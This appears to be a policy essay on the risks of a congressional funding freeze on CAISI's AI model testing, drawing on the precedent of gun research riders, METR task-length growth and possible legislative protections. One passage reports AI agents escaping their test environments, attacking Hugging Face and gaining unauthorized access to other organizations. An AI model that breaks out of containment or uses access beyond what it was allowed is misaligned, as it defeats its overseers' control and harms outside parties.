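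All three cases involved speech, bias or elections, subjects on which the parties accuse each other of bad faith. Tests of whether a model can break into a power grid have support in both parties. A vague AI clause would therefore probably do the most damage to research on persuasion, political bias and propaganda, and less to tests of hacking and weapons knowledge.

AI researchers would also respond differently from gun researchers. A public health scientist who stopped studying guns in 1997 often moved to another subject, such as obesity. An AI evaluator who leaves CAISI can do similar work at an AI company the next month, probably for several times the pay. The research would continue, but the company would own the results and decide which to publish. If so, the comparison holds better for public knowledge than for research as a whole.

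### Whether delay would cost more

The evaluation group METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, timing each task by how long a skilled person needs. In March 2025 it estimated that the length a model could manage with 50 percent reliability had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The growth in task length during a freeze would be

2^(months of freeze ÷ months per doubling)

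If the length of tasks that models can handle keeps doubling every seven months, CAISI would return from a one-year freeze to models that could handle tasks about 3.3 times as long as when it stopped. METR found that task length doubled faster after 2023, roughly every four months, and at that pace the increase would be eightfold. A six-year freeze, as long as the one on fuel economy, would mean an increase of about 1,200 times even at the slower rate. That number is not a literal forecast, but test tasks written before such a freeze would be useless after it.

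Six years ago, in December 2020, ChatGPT was still two years from release and the federal government had no institute for testing AI models. The fuel economy freeze lasted at least twice as long as CAISI has existed.

If the January 2026 spending law had banned CAISI from examining AI models for one year, the ban would have been in force in July, when an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Smalley, Anthropic then warned that its own models had also broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to other organizations. CAISI could not have examined either company's models in response.

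Evidence about AI probably goes out of date faster than evidence about guns, so a freeze of the same length would destroy more of its value. This does not prove that the freeze would lead to more deaths. Better research on guns might have saved some of the people who died during two decades of neglect. The harm from losing AI tests depends on accidents and attacks that may never happen, and on whether federal testers would have prevented them.

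Testers could recover some of the evidence later. They can run a new test on an old AI model if its developer has published it or kept a copy, whereas nobody can now measure the gas that a manure lagoon gave off in 2012. But testers could no longer warn people before the model's release.

### The case for waiting

The best argument for a freeze is that early rules can lock in mistakes. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and the European Union's AI law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 poses "systemic risk". Both thresholds are based on the assumption that a model's abilities depend mainly on the computing power used to train it. But developers soon began to get much of their improvement by letting models reason for longer before answering, which a count of training calculations largely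 leaves out. Rules based on such thresholds can therefore burden harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI law's requirements for high-risk systems because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply weren't ready.

These are mistakes, though lawmakers could fix them. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and Colorado replaced its AI law before enforcing it. Rules are harder to change once companies have spent money complying with them and an agency has hired staff to enforce them, so moving slowly has some value.

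But this argument for delaying rules is also a reason to keep testing. Regulators choose bad thresholds when they know too little about which models are dangerous, and they would learn that through evaluation. A freeze on testing would leave them as short of evidence as NHTSA was in 2001. Anyone sincerely worried about premature AI rules would want Congress to leave CAISI's testing alone, and ideally to fund more of it.

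### Protections that money and wording can provide

The easiest way to protect AI research is to write an exemption into the rider itself, a protection the CDC never got for gun research. The exemption could read "nothing in this section limits research, testing, data collection or the publication of results".

Congress can also use riders to protect research. Section 530 of the 2026 law bars the Justice Department and the Drug Enforcement Administration from spending money in violation of a 2014 law that allows research on industrial hemp. Section 542 stops the Commerce Department (NIST's parent), NASA and the NSF from changing the rates at which they reimburse universities for overhead. A similar clause could bar the Commerce Department from closing CAISI or withholding its results.

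Protective clauses have the same weaknesses as hostile ones. They can lapse. Picon reports that negotiators left a ban on Interior Department staff cuts out of the 2026 package. Agencies may also ignore them. The Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group, reports that Senate appropriators have flagged the administration's failure to comply with earlier limits on cuts within the NSF. To enforce a clause, someone with a legal stake would have to sue, and supporters of AI testing would have trouble finding such a person.

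Funding bans already expire every year and Congress renews them, so an expiry date would help less than it seems to unless renewal takes a separate decision. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a useful model, a June draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan that would block some state AI laws for three years. To extend the block, supporters would have to win a new vote, while opponents would not have to act.

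Money from outside the annual bill would give CAISI more protection. Congress could let it charge developers for tests or give it several years' funding at once. A clause limited to "this Act" would miss leftover funds, but drafters know how to cover them. Section 505 of the 2026 law, which limits agencies' ability to shift money between programs, already covers funds from earlier acts and accounts filled by fees. Section 542 covers money from "this or prior" spending acts and anything "otherwise made available". A testing ban with the same wording would cover both the fees and the leftover funds.

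Fees would also make CAISI depend on the companies it tests. A developer that disliked a result could take its next model and its fees elsewhere, at least while testing remained voluntary.

Congress can also cut the funding of an agency outside the annual appropriations process. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is funded by the Federal Reserve, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. The next year, Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half, using the same budget bill that had earlier contained the state AI moratorium. The cut needed a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, which is still harder than keeping an existing rider in a spending bill.

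An ordinary funding ban can't stop states from spending their own money, so California, New York and Illinois could still require independent tests or run their own. Congress could stop them by preempting state law, or it could set grant conditions that would cost them federal money if they continued. States also lack the classified information that makes federal tests of weapons knowledge useful.

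The Supreme Court's decisions on grant conditions give private funders the firmest legal position. A university would need to keep separate accounts, staff time and perhaps computers for the privately funded work. The law would not protect the university from subpoenas and lawsuits like those Stanford faced, so a foundation that wanted the research to survive might also have to pay for lawyers.

A rider could not stop foreign institutes from testing American models as long as the developers allowed it, but it could cut them off from American officials. One of the clauses that Democrats removed in 2026 would have barred the Justice Department from working with British, European or Chinese regulators on company mergers. A similar clause covering NIST and AI models could forbid CAISI's staff to help the British institute confirm a dangerous flaw it had found in an American model.
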